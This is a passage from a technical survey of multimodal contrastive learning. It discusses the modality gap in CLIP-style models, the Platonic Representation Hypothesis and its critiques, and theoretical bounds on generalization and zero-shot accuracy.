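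Temperature also affects how the vectors spread within each modality. In the digit test, the similarities at low temperatures were bunched together, with true pairs well below 1. At high temperatures, true pairs were close to 1 and mismatched pairs ranged from −1 to 1. A linear classifier recognised the digits with 92.2% accuracy at τ = 0.01 and 97.2% at τ = 1.0.

To measure retrieval and zero-shot classification, which the digit experiment did not cover, Mager and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on MSCOCO with several losses. One loss, xNCE, randomly swaps some images and captions in the list of negatives, so that an image also has to be less similar to other *images* than to its own caption. Moving the two modalities apart then raises the loss. Another, regularised InfoNCE, adds terms that pull each image and its caption together and spread the vectors out.

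| Training | Distance between averages | Modality classifier | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Regularised InfoNCE | 0.12 | 80.4% | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

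Raising the temperature removed the gap but ruined zero-shot classification. It also made broad categories easier to identify from the vectors. A linear classifier for 80 object types scored 70.5 out of 100 on the image vectors, compared with 18.2 after training at a low temperature. High temperatures seem to favour broad groups over the fine distinctions needed to pick one caption out of many.

The size of the gap does not determine accuracy. Regularised InfoNCE and xNCE with 1% swapped had the same distance between the average image and text embeddings, but their zero-shot accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

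### Captions that say less than the image

A photograph usually contains much more information than its caption, and Schrodi and colleagues argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2025) that this imbalance produces the gap. In Yi and colleagues' interpretation, the imbalance prevents the images from having the same pattern of similarities to one another as their captions have, so matching images and captions cannot align perfectly. They suspect that the imbalance also leads to dimension collapse, but they do not prove this and leave the causes of collapse open.

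Chowers and colleagues give a counterexample in which two images share one caption. The caption cannot distinguish the images, yet the loss is lowest when all three vectors coincide, which leaves no gap. But the example has no other captions, so nothing pushes the images away from their shared caption. It shows that an imbalance need not cause a gap, but imbalance could still contribute to one in a large dataset. Mager and colleagues' digit experiment is stronger evidence that imbalance is not necessary for a gap, because both encoders received equally informative pictures.

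*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) looks at the distribution of all vectors instead of individual pairs. With very large batches, the negatives affect each vector through a smooth average over the other modality's whole distribution. The paper describes the gap as an effect of these distributions, and the gap can persist while retrieval works well. It suggests that closing the gap may require controlling how far the two distributions diverge, as well as pulling partners together. This is consistent with Mager and colleagues' experiment, in which the losses that reduced the gap did more than pull partners together.

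### Whether closing the gap helps

In the worked example, removing the offset doesn't change how captions are ranked for any image, so it cannot change zero-shot accuracy. Chowers and colleagues proved this more generally for any shift at right angles to all the differences between the text vectors, because such a shift changes the squared distance from a given image to every caption by the same amount.

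In real models, the gap is only approximately at right angles to those differences, and simple corrections can reduce accuracy. Yi and colleagues compared several corrections on a CLIP model that had a gap of 71 degrees and classified 63.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. None improved its accuracy. Shifting one modality towards the other and rescaling the vectors reduced the gap to 52 degrees and accuracy to 60.4%. Projecting both modalities onto their shared dimensions reduced the gap slightly more, to 50 degrees, and lowered accuracy only to 62.5%. Deleting the dimensions that contribute most to the gap, a method from Schrodi and colleagues, reduced the gap only to 70 degrees but cut accuracy to 49.5%.

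Chowers and colleagues avoid most of the damage by removing only the part of the gap at right angles to the variation among the texts, which left accuracy unchanged in their tests. With many different texts, this part may be small. In that case, they ignore the directions in which the texts vary least so that they can remove more of the gap. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in their ImageNet and MSCOCO tests.

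Closing the gap makes the model more robust, with robustness defined here as the probability that the model's answer stays the same when random noise is added to the text vectors. The noise matters more for distant images, just as a small rotation of a ruler moves its far end more than its near end. The worked example with λ = 0.8 compares an image's own caption with an unrelated one, after a little independent noise is added to both. Closing the gap reduces the random part of this comparison by about 45%, while the true difference stays the same.

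Experiments on several models agreed with this prediction. Closing the gap made answers more stable under random noise and when the vectors were stored with fewer digits. In the ImageNet and MSCOCO tests, robustness improved by up to about ten percentage points, but this measure counts any unchanged answer as robust, even if it is wrong. A more practical test used rephrased answers to questions about pictures. Accuracy on the rephrased answers still rose as the gap closed, even though rephrasing shifts the text vectors in related ways, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

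Grouping by meaning, unlike ranking, depends on actual distances. If photographs and captions of cats have opposite offsets, the centre of the cat group lies between them, and each vector's squared distance from that centre grows by the square of the offset's length. Searching a mixed collection of images and texts poses a similar problem. In Grassucci and colleagues' example, a text query to the model trained with InfoNCE returned only texts, while their model, which has almost no gap, returned both texts and images.

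One training method adds two terms to InfoNCE. The first pulls the embeddings of each matching image and text together, and the second spreads out the midpoints of the pairs. On MSCOCO, the method reduced the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding from 0.47 to 0.03. Automatically found groups matched the true categories better, with the score rising from 13.0 to 23.6 out of 100, but the share of searches whose first result was correct fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. On the simpler CIFAR-10 images, the distance fell from 0.86 to 0.09, but the grouping score barely changed (67.0 to 67.9).

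Moving the averages closer together was not the only cause of the improvement on MSCOCO. Training with a fixed temperature had already reduced the distance between them to 0.12, but the grouping score stayed at 13.0. Grassucci and colleagues' method also raised the average similarity of partners to 0.77, compared with 0.34 for ordinary InfoNCE and 0.63 for the fixed temperature. A separate test on MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, better isolates the effect of the gap. The researchers shifted the vectors of an already trained model until the gap was zero, which raised the grouping score by 17.5 points and hardly changed retrieval.

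## What measurements of trained models show about alignment

Researchers can also study alignment by measuring the vectors of large trained models. They have located the layers where the vectors for pictures and words with the same meaning become similar, and counted the dimensions an embedding space hardly uses. Comparisons of separately trained image and language models suggest that some agreement between the two modalities arises without contrastive training on image-text pairs.

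### Pictures of words inside an image encoder

A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and CLIP's loss compares only the final vectors. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) examined the intermediate layers of image encoders only. They rendered words as pictures in many fonts and sizes, so that the same encoder could process a photograph of a horse and the written word "horse". Their results on text therefore describe how an image encoder handles writing, and don't involve CLIP's text encoder.

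At each layer, a simple linear classifier was trained to recognise 143 kinds of object from photographs and tested on their written names. Another was trained on the names and tested on the photographs, and the two accuracies were averaged. This cross-modal transfer works only if the layer represents a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" similarly, at least in the directions the classifier uses.

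The comparison covered three encoders of about a billion parameters, trained on the same data. The CLIP encoder learned from images with captions, while DINO and MAE (masked autoencoder) learned from images alone. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of an image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts.

CLIP's recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and its recognition of written words from about 60%. Transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 90%. DINO and MAE recognised both well by 60–70% of the way through, but transfer stayed near chance in every layer, so an encoder can recognise photographs of horses and the written word "horse" without connecting them.

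The rise in CLIP's last layers might have come from spelling, so Karki and colleagues also compared each correct word with an unrelated word that differed by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers of all three encoders, a photograph was about equally similar to both words, but in CLIP's deepest layers it was clearly more similar to the correct one. CLIP also matched pictures of fruit with written phrases such as "3 apples" more often than chance, but its accuracy was low, and it did worst on left and right.

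The difference was smaller for the largest image-only model, a DINO model with 7 billion parameters, which had clear transfer in its deep layers. DINO models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters had little. The largest model was also trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, so its advantage could come from its size, its data or both. Karki and colleagues also tested 2-billion-parameter models trained on images selected for containing text. One selection kept about half the images, and the other kept only 1.3%, mostly documents, charts and tables. Transfer improved modestly but remained well below that of CLIP or the largest DINO model.

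Captions plausibly explain CLIP's advantage. Karki and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues that about half of CLIP's training images contain writing, which the caption usually repeats. A picture of the word "horse" and a photograph of a horse can therefore both have captions that mention a horse, and the loss pulls both pictures towards similar text vectors. The 7-billion-parameter DINO model suggests that captions are not strictly necessary for transfer. As Karki and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier can also extract information from a layer even if the model never uses that information.

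### Dimensions that hardly vary

In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) computed one covariance matrix for the final embeddings of about a million texts and another for those of more than a million images. They scaled each matrix to a total variance of 1 and averaged the two. The eigenvectors of the averaged matrix are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and each eigenvalue is the share of the variance along its direction.

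In six CLIP and SigLIP models, the eigenvalues decreased gradually and then dropped sharply at about 10^(−3.6), or 0.025% of the variance. Grzywaczewski and colleagues call the directions with eigenvalues below this level noise dimensions. They deleted these dimensions from every vector and measured how often the correct ImageNet class was among the five most similar. For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions.

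| Model | Dimensions | Noise dimensions | Accuracy, all dimensions | Accuracy without noise dimensions | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The comparison with random deletion is less informative than it appears, because the 164 noise dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14 account for at most 4% of the variance, while 164 random directions out of 768 account for 21% on average. Deleting directions with so little variance should change few predictions, whatever they encode.

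Deleting the noise dimensions also slightly raised the average cosine similarity between images and their captions, by 0.0009 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and by 0.010 for the largest SigLIP 2 model. Grzywaczewski and colleagues leave open whether these dimensions are connected with the modality gap.

Repeating the calculation within single ImageNet classes gives stronger evidence that the noise dimensions belong to the model. For the two models with the most noise dimensions in the table's CLIP and SigLIP 2 rows, the lowest-variance directions within a class overlapped with the noise dimensions by more than 90%. But "noise" may be too strong a word, because a direction that hardly varies in one collection of images may carry information about another. The images with the largest components in these dimensions were mostly placeholders that websites display when a picture is unavailable. When the researchers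 estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, pictures related to Marvel films had the largest components instead.

### Models trained separately

Contrastive training may not be the only way to align images and texts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities converge to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall; images and texts correspond to the shadows.

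In their theoretical argument, one contrastive model is trained only on images and another only on texts. Each model's true pairs come from events that happen close together in time. As with image-text pairs, the ideal similarity is the pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one text, and each identifies the event, then two images co-occur exactly as often as the two corresponding texts. Both models therefore have the same ideal similarities, although neither was trained on the other modality. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if an image or text loses information about the event, as a caption such as "Sunday afternoon" does.

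Testing the hypothesis requires a different measure from cross-modal alignment. Two separately trained models have unrelated coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so the similarity between an image vector from one and a text vector from the other has no meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compare which *inputs* each model places close together. For *n* image-text pairs, let $A_k(i)$ be the *k* images nearest to image *i*, and $B_k(i)$ the *k* texts nearest to text *i*. The mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common:

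$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_k(i)\cap B_k(i)|}{k}$$

In this invented example with six pairs and *k* = 2, the image model groups pictures partly by their setting, and the language model groups captions mostly by their subject.

| Pair | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dog on a beach | 4, 5 | 2, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 2. Dog on a sofa | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 of 2 |
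| 3. Cat on a sofa | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 4. Cat on a beach | 1, 5 | 1, 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 5. Boat near a beach | 1, 4 | 1, 6 | 1 of 2 |
| 6. Boat in a harbour | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 1 of 2 |

The similarity is (½ + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½)/6, or about 0.67. Unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.4 here.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with *k* = 10, so the chance level was about 0.01. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, but the highest score was 0.16. They left open whether this counts as strong or weak agreement. Language models agreed more with CLIP's image encoders than with image-only models, so training on captions made a difference. More detailed captions also raised the scores.

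### From a thousand images to fifteen million

With only 1,024 pairs, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For an image model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA), the score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. When both models were of the same modality, the score was still between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

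Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the two models may find good but different matches. The image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same make of car.

Relative to chance, agreement grew with the size of the collection. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 pairs is about 14 times the chance level, and 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score of 0.008 cannot be evidence that the models are converging to the same representation. The score stayed stable when *k* was always 1% of the collection, but in the largest collection that means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours. On this reading, the original test, which used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 (also about 1%), measured agreement on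 broad categories.

They also tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not continue the earlier trend. Lines fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than a simple average would have. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

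Koepke and colleagues made a finer comparison by ranking all the distances between items in each model, using ImageNet photographs with long generated captions. Rankings from an image model and a language model correlated only 51–58% as strongly as rankings from two image models. Lengthening the captions beyond 100–250 words did not raise the correlation between image and language models further, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

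They conclude that image and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this less well. When they ranked distances only within single ImageNet classes, the correlation between image and language models was 77–85% as high as the correlation between image models. The percentage was similar for a much coarser comparison, between the average positions of the classes, at about 84% (0.79 for image and language models against 0.94 for image models).

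### Correcting for width and depth

Some measures of similarity rise with the size of a model even when there is nothing to measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model. After centring the tables to obtain $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$, it calculates the cosine between them, as if each table were one long vector:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert}$$

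If two models assign independent random *d*-dimensional vectors to the same *n* inputs, their centred kernel alignment (CKA) is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). Two unrelated models with 1,024 dimensions would therefore score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. High dimension does not inflate mutual nearest-neighbour similarity in this way, because its chance level depends only on *n* and the number of neighbours, *k*.

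Model depth can inflate either measure because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores serves as a threshold. The calibrated score is zero if the real score does not exceed this threshold, and otherwise it is the excess divided by the largest possible excess. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

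Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 combinations of image and language models, using the original 1,024 pairs. It reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies the Aristotelian one. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not strictly local, so the agreement that survives the correction may still be coarse.

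### Replies and newer tests

Brian Cheung, one of the four original proponents, returned to the subject in Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*. The study found large differences between images that an average score does not show. Image-language agreement was up to twice as high for images that four vision models represented similarly as for images on which those models differed. The study does not answer the objections about scale.

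*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies more directly, arguing that the conclusions conflict because the tests differ in strictness. With *k* fixed, the tenth neighbour is closer to the query in a larger collection, so the score falls at least partly because the test is finer. Koepke and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also found stable scores when *k* was a fixed percentage of the collection. The two groups still disagree about how fine the agreement must be to count as convergence.

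Shi and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues, arguing that calibrating the *highest* score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from the features of single models, without comparing images and texts. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that convergence in overall distances remains an open question.

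The trend with newer language models appears to depend on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3. The correlation between agreement with DINOv3 and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement with DINOv3 did not correlate significantly with performance in mathematics.

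Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. They scored higher than the paired encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, even though contrastive training had aligned those encoders directly. A model can match each image with its caption without giving the two the same neighbours. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer multimodal model, is excellent at retrieval and also had the highest neighbour agreement. All these tests used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they do not address the criticism that such agreement is coarse.

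Agreement between separately trained models was highest in later layers, but never in the final ones. About 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions were enough to preserve most of this agreement.

### From similarity to its causes

A high neighbour score shows that two models group the same inputs in similar ways, but this similarity could have many causes. The models might agree because they describe the same world, because their data come from the same parts of the internet, or because their developers made similar choices. Better language models also tend to be larger and trained on more data, so a correlation between neighbour scores and performance does not separate these factors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about. If a vector responds to horses and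 also to cows at dusk, correlations alone do not establish whether it represents horses, with occasional errors, or "horses or cows at dusk".

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) isolated the effect of the training pairs by changing them and keeping the rest of the training the same. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give two related inputs similar vectors, while a separate loss term prevents all vectors from becoming the same. They proved that a JEPA trained on images and another trained on texts learn the same vectors, up to a rotation, under strong conditions: each input must identify the state of the world it describes, the two models' training pairs must link the same states, and the best solution must be unique up to rotation.

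Their experiments compared different ways of forming pairs from the same texts. Pairing two descriptions of one scene usually produced more agreement with image models than pairing two altered copies of one description. It also required far fewer training samples than next-word prediction. On the original 1,024 pairs, it scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while next-word prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million. With 900 million samples, a text model with 109 million parameters trained on paired descriptions scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters and 0.124 for CLIP's text encoder. Scale is therefore not the only cause of agreement. However, the text model still benefits indirectly from images, because they determine which descriptions are paired.

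Even if two models' embeddings agreed perfectly up to a rotation, they would not form a joint embedding space, because the rotation must be found before an image can be compared with a text. In the theorem's idealised setting, it can be found from as many image-text pairs as there are dimensions. Balestriero and LeCun also estimated the match between the two models' embeddings without pairs, from the geometry of unpaired images and captions. The correct class was then among the top five for 64% of images in a test with 100 ImageNet classes, whereas CLIP ViT-L/14 achieves 91.2% with all 1,000.

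## Proved bounds for pretraining and zero-shot classification

Measurements apply only to the models and images that researchers tested. A guarantee about other images has to relate the training pairs to the contrastive loss on new pairs from the same source, and then that loss to the error on a task that a user defines later. Most theorems cover only part of this argument.

### From training pairs to new pairs

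The training loss is an estimate in two respects. It averages over *n* true pairs instead of all possible pairs, and it compares each of them with *m* negatives instead of all possible captions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, analyse the two errors separately. The loss they want to be low on new data is

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\;\tau\log\,\mathbb E_{y'}\,e^{(s(x,y')-s(x,y))/\tau}$$

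where (*x*, *y*) is a true pair, *y*′ is a random caption and *s* is the similarity. This is one direction of InfoNCE with unlimited negatives, multiplied by the temperature. In training, *n* pairs share one pool of *m* negatives. Li and colleagues proved that the training loss and the loss on new data then differ by at most an amount of order 1/√*m* + 1/√*n*, with high probability and for every network in a given class.

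Earlier bounds loosen as the number of negatives, *m*, grows. According to Li and colleagues, a 2019 bound by Saunshi and colleagues is of order *m*/√*n*, and a 2023 bound by Lei and colleagues is of order log *m*/√*n*. The table compares the three formulas for a million pairs, with all constants set to 1.

| Negatives *m* | *m*/√*n* | log *m*/√*n* | 1/√*m* + 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
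| 10,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The older bounds compare the training loss with the expected loss for the same number of negatives, *m*, so they leave out the error from using only *m* negatives. The newer bound includes this error, which shrinks as *m* grows.

The formula also shows which kind of data is in short supply. With a million pairs and 10,000 negatives, quadrupling the negatives lowers the total from 0.011 to 0.006, while quadrupling the pairs lowers it only to 0.0105. With a million of each, quadrupling either has the same effect. If every pair had its own fresh negatives, known to be irrelevant, the order would improve to 1/*m* + 1/√*n*, and with a million pairs, 1,000 negatives per pair would be enough to make the first term as small as the second.

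At low temperatures, the bound's constants matter more than its order. For similarities between −1 and 1, the 1/√*m* part includes a factor of e^(4/τ). This is about 55 at τ = 1, but about 10¹⁷⁴ at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, so the bound is vacuous there. The proof uses one fully connected network for both halves of a pair. It also assumes the negatives are independent of the true pairs, but in CLIP's batches each negative is also some other image's true caption.

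Li and colleagues tested the predicted trade-off by training CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million web pairs, using pools of negatives from 1% to 100% of the dataset's size. Their training method processes small batches but approximates a comparison with the whole pool. ImageNet accuracy and retrieval improved as the pool grew, then levelled off at a pool size between √*n* and *n*, but closer to *n*. That fits the theorem for shared negatives better than the one for fresh negatives. However, the largest dataset was only 2.3 times the size of the smallest, which is too narrow a range to establish how the levelling-off point grows with *n*.

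*Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) treats a whole batch as one example to avoid the dependence between pairs. Its bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss shrinks as the number of batches grows, and it applies to small batches too. However, counting batches instead of pairs makes the sample much smaller, since CLIP's 400 million pairs make only about 12,000 batches of 32,768.

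### From low loss to good ranking

A low loss on new pairs is useful only if it leads to good decisions. Li and colleagues measure ranking quality, the probability that an image is more similar to its true caption than to a random one, with ties counting half. If 𝓔* is the best possible quality and 𝓛* the lowest possible loss, every similarity *s* satisfies

$$\mathcal E^*-\mathcal E(s)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\tau}\big(\mathcal L(s)-\mathcal L^*\big)}$$

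Ranking quality therefore approaches the best possible as the loss approaches its minimum, a property called statistical consistency. Dividing 𝓛 by τ puts the loss back in its usual units, so the temperature cancels from the inequality.

In the earlier example of dog and cat photographs, the best possible ranking quality is 0.65, because half of all random captions are of the same type as the true one. A model that gives every caption the same similarity has a ranking quality of 0.5 and an excess loss of 0.19. Its ranking quality is 0.15 below the best possible, and the inequality guarantees that this gap is at most 0.62.

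Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires an excess loss of at most 0.00005. The inequality takes the square root of a quantity that shrinks like 1/√*n* and 1/√*m*, so halving the guaranteed shortfall requires 16 times as many pairs and negatives. Good ranking in this sense is also a weak property when there are many classes. If an image's correct description ranks above a random wrong one 99% of the time, about ten of 999 wrong descriptions still rank above the correct one.

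### Captions as links between images

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) take a different approach to classification tasks in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, by relating image-text training to image-only training. In the image-only version, each true pair consists of two images drawn independently from those that occur with a randomly chosen caption. The caption "my dog", for example, may pair photos of two beagles that look quite different. Zhang and colleagues proved that both kinds of training lead to the same image vectors, up to scaling and rotation, if the encoders exactly minimise the spectral loss, a simpler relative of InfoNCE.

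Their bound is for a linear classifier trained on the image vectors with labels, so it does not cover zero-shot classification. Apart from constants and a term for finite samples, the error is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\sigma_{k+1}^2}$$

Here α is the share of true pairs in which the image and the caption belong to different classes, and *k* is the number of dimensions. The number σ is a singular value of a scaled table of how often each image and caption occur together. It is smaller when captions connect the images well and larger when the images fall into many separate groups. With α = 0.05 and σ² = 0.5, the ratio is 0.10. If every caption occurred with only one image, all the singular values would be 1 and the bound would be infinite.

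Zhang and colleagues estimated the mismatch α from the vectors of trained models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. It was 0.60 for CLIP and 0.85 for SimCLR, a method that pairs altered copies of the same image. Even 0.60 is too high for a useful bound, so the estimates only support comparing the two methods. The researchers also gave SimCLR extra true pairs by matching each image with its nearest neighbour according to CLIP. This raised a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 61.2% to 67.4%. But that CLIP model had learned from far more images than SimCLR, so the gain cannot be attributed to captions alone.

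### A margin that guarantees zero-shot accuracy

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes each step of CLIP's training as a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. A user's zero-shot task is similar, but uses different texts to describe the classes. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem based on this similarity.

They assume that each image shares one feature from a fixed list with its caption, such as "stop sign", and that the image and caption are otherwise independent. They also assume that good encoders exist. For those encoders, matching images and texts are more similar than mismatched ones by a margin γ, except with probability α, and similarities for the same feature vary by at most β on average. If a trained model's loss is within ε of the good encoders' loss, the probability that the right class is missing from the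 *r* most similar prompts is at most ε′/log(1 + *r*). For unit vectors and batches of *B* pairs,

$$\varepsilon'=(C_B+2)\Big[\varepsilon+\frac{C}{\tau}\big(B\alpha+(B\beta)^{1/3}\big)+2B\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}\Big]$$

where *C* grows only logarithmically and $C_B$ is roughly 1 divided by *B* times the frequency of the rarest feature.

The division by log(1 + *r*) comes from the smallest loss an image can have when its right class is missing from the top *r*. In that case, at least *r* wrong prompts are at least as similar to the image as the right one, so the loss for that image is at least log(1 + *r*). If the average loss is at most ε′, this can happen for at most a fraction ε′/log(1 + *r*) of images.

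Mehta and Harchaoui object that the bound grows with the batch size. The effect is large even in the ideal case of a perfectly trained model with no exceptions to the margin and no variation (ε = α = β = 0). With 1,000 equally common features, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error of the top prediction is 15% for batches of 64, 39% for batches of 1,000 and about 870% for batches of 32,768. Chen and colleagues had read their theorem as favouring large batches because these reduce $C_B$. Larger batches do reduce the ε term. With 1,000 equally common features, the β term also falls until *B* reaches about 1,000, and then rises. The α and γ terms rise with every increase in *B*.

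A margin of 0.2 would reduce the 870% to about 0.04%. But with batches of 32,768, even an exception rate of one in a million makes the term with α about 3.3, which is enough to make the bound vacuous.

Mehta and Harchaoui also point out that the bound may stay above zero even when the model fully minimises its loss and the task has the same data distribution as training. They add that the bound does not depend explicitly on the quality of the prompts. Chen and colleagues assume each prompt is a random caption with the right feature, but they extend the theorem to limited shifts in the images and prompts.

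The analysis still led to a practical improvement. InfoNCE's gradient nearly vanishes once the margin is a few times the temperature τ, so training can stop with a margin close to τ even when a much larger one is possible. In a linear example, Chen and colleagues proved that adding a small term to the loss that rewards similarity between true pairs enlarges the margin. For models trained on 3 million pairs, this term raised average zero-shot accuracy on six datasets from 39.2% to 41.3%, although accuracy on a texture dataset fell from 21.2% to 19.6%.

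### Approximately sufficient encoders

In statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it keeps everything the data reveal about some unknown quantity. Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, measure how far an image encoder *f* falls short of this by the information about the caption that it loses:

$$\text{Suff}(f)=I(x;y)-I(f(x);y)$$

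*I* is mutual information, and a lower value is better. In the dog and cat example, an encoder that gives every photograph the same vector loses all 0.19 units of information, while one that distinguishes dogs from cats loses none, even if it discards colours that never appear in captions.

This measure alone cannot guarantee zero-shot accuracy, because an encoder that stored each photograph as a compressed file would also lose nothing. Oko and colleagues therefore define a second measure, Suff(*S*), for the score *S*, which is the similarity divided by the temperature. The score implies a probability for each caption given an image, and for each image given a caption. Suff(*S*) compares the true and implied probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is the average divergence, summed over both directions, and is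 zero only if the score equals the pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

If each image is compared with *K* captions, including its own, then

$$\text{Suff}(S)\;\le\;\big(\text{loss of }S-\text{lowest possible loss}\big)\Big(1+\frac{C}{K}\Big)$$

A model with nearly the lowest possible loss is thus approximately sufficient. The error here is a multiple of the excess loss, so it disappears at the exact minimum for any *K*, unlike the additive error in Wang and Isola's limit for many negatives. But *C* grows as a power of the largest possible value of e^*S*, which is e¹⁰⁰ at τ = 0.01. The theorem also requires that no image and caption occur together vastly more or less often than chance, which a caption that fits only one photograph on the web would violate.

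The zero-shot classifier in their theorem uses *M* random captions for each class. It averages e^*S* over those captions and multiplies the average by the frequency of the class. Ordinary zero-shot classification with one prompt per class corresponds to *M* = 1 and equally common classes. Oko and colleagues assume that, once the caption is known, the image reveals nothing more about the label. The average divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones is then at most

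$$\text{Suff}(S)+C\,\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{M}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the fact that processing two distributions in the same way, here by converting captions into labels, cannot make them easier to tell apart. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 means that the classifier's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible.

To include the number of training pairs, Oko and colleagues need a model of the data. Theirs is a pair of trees with a common root. The root might be "animal", which generates a face and a body in the image tree and a subject and a verb in the text tree, and so on down to pixels and words. The image and the text are independent given the root, so the ideal score depends only on what each reveals about it:

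$$S^*(x,y)=\log\sum_{s}\frac{P(s\mid x)\,P(s\mid y)}{P(s)}$$

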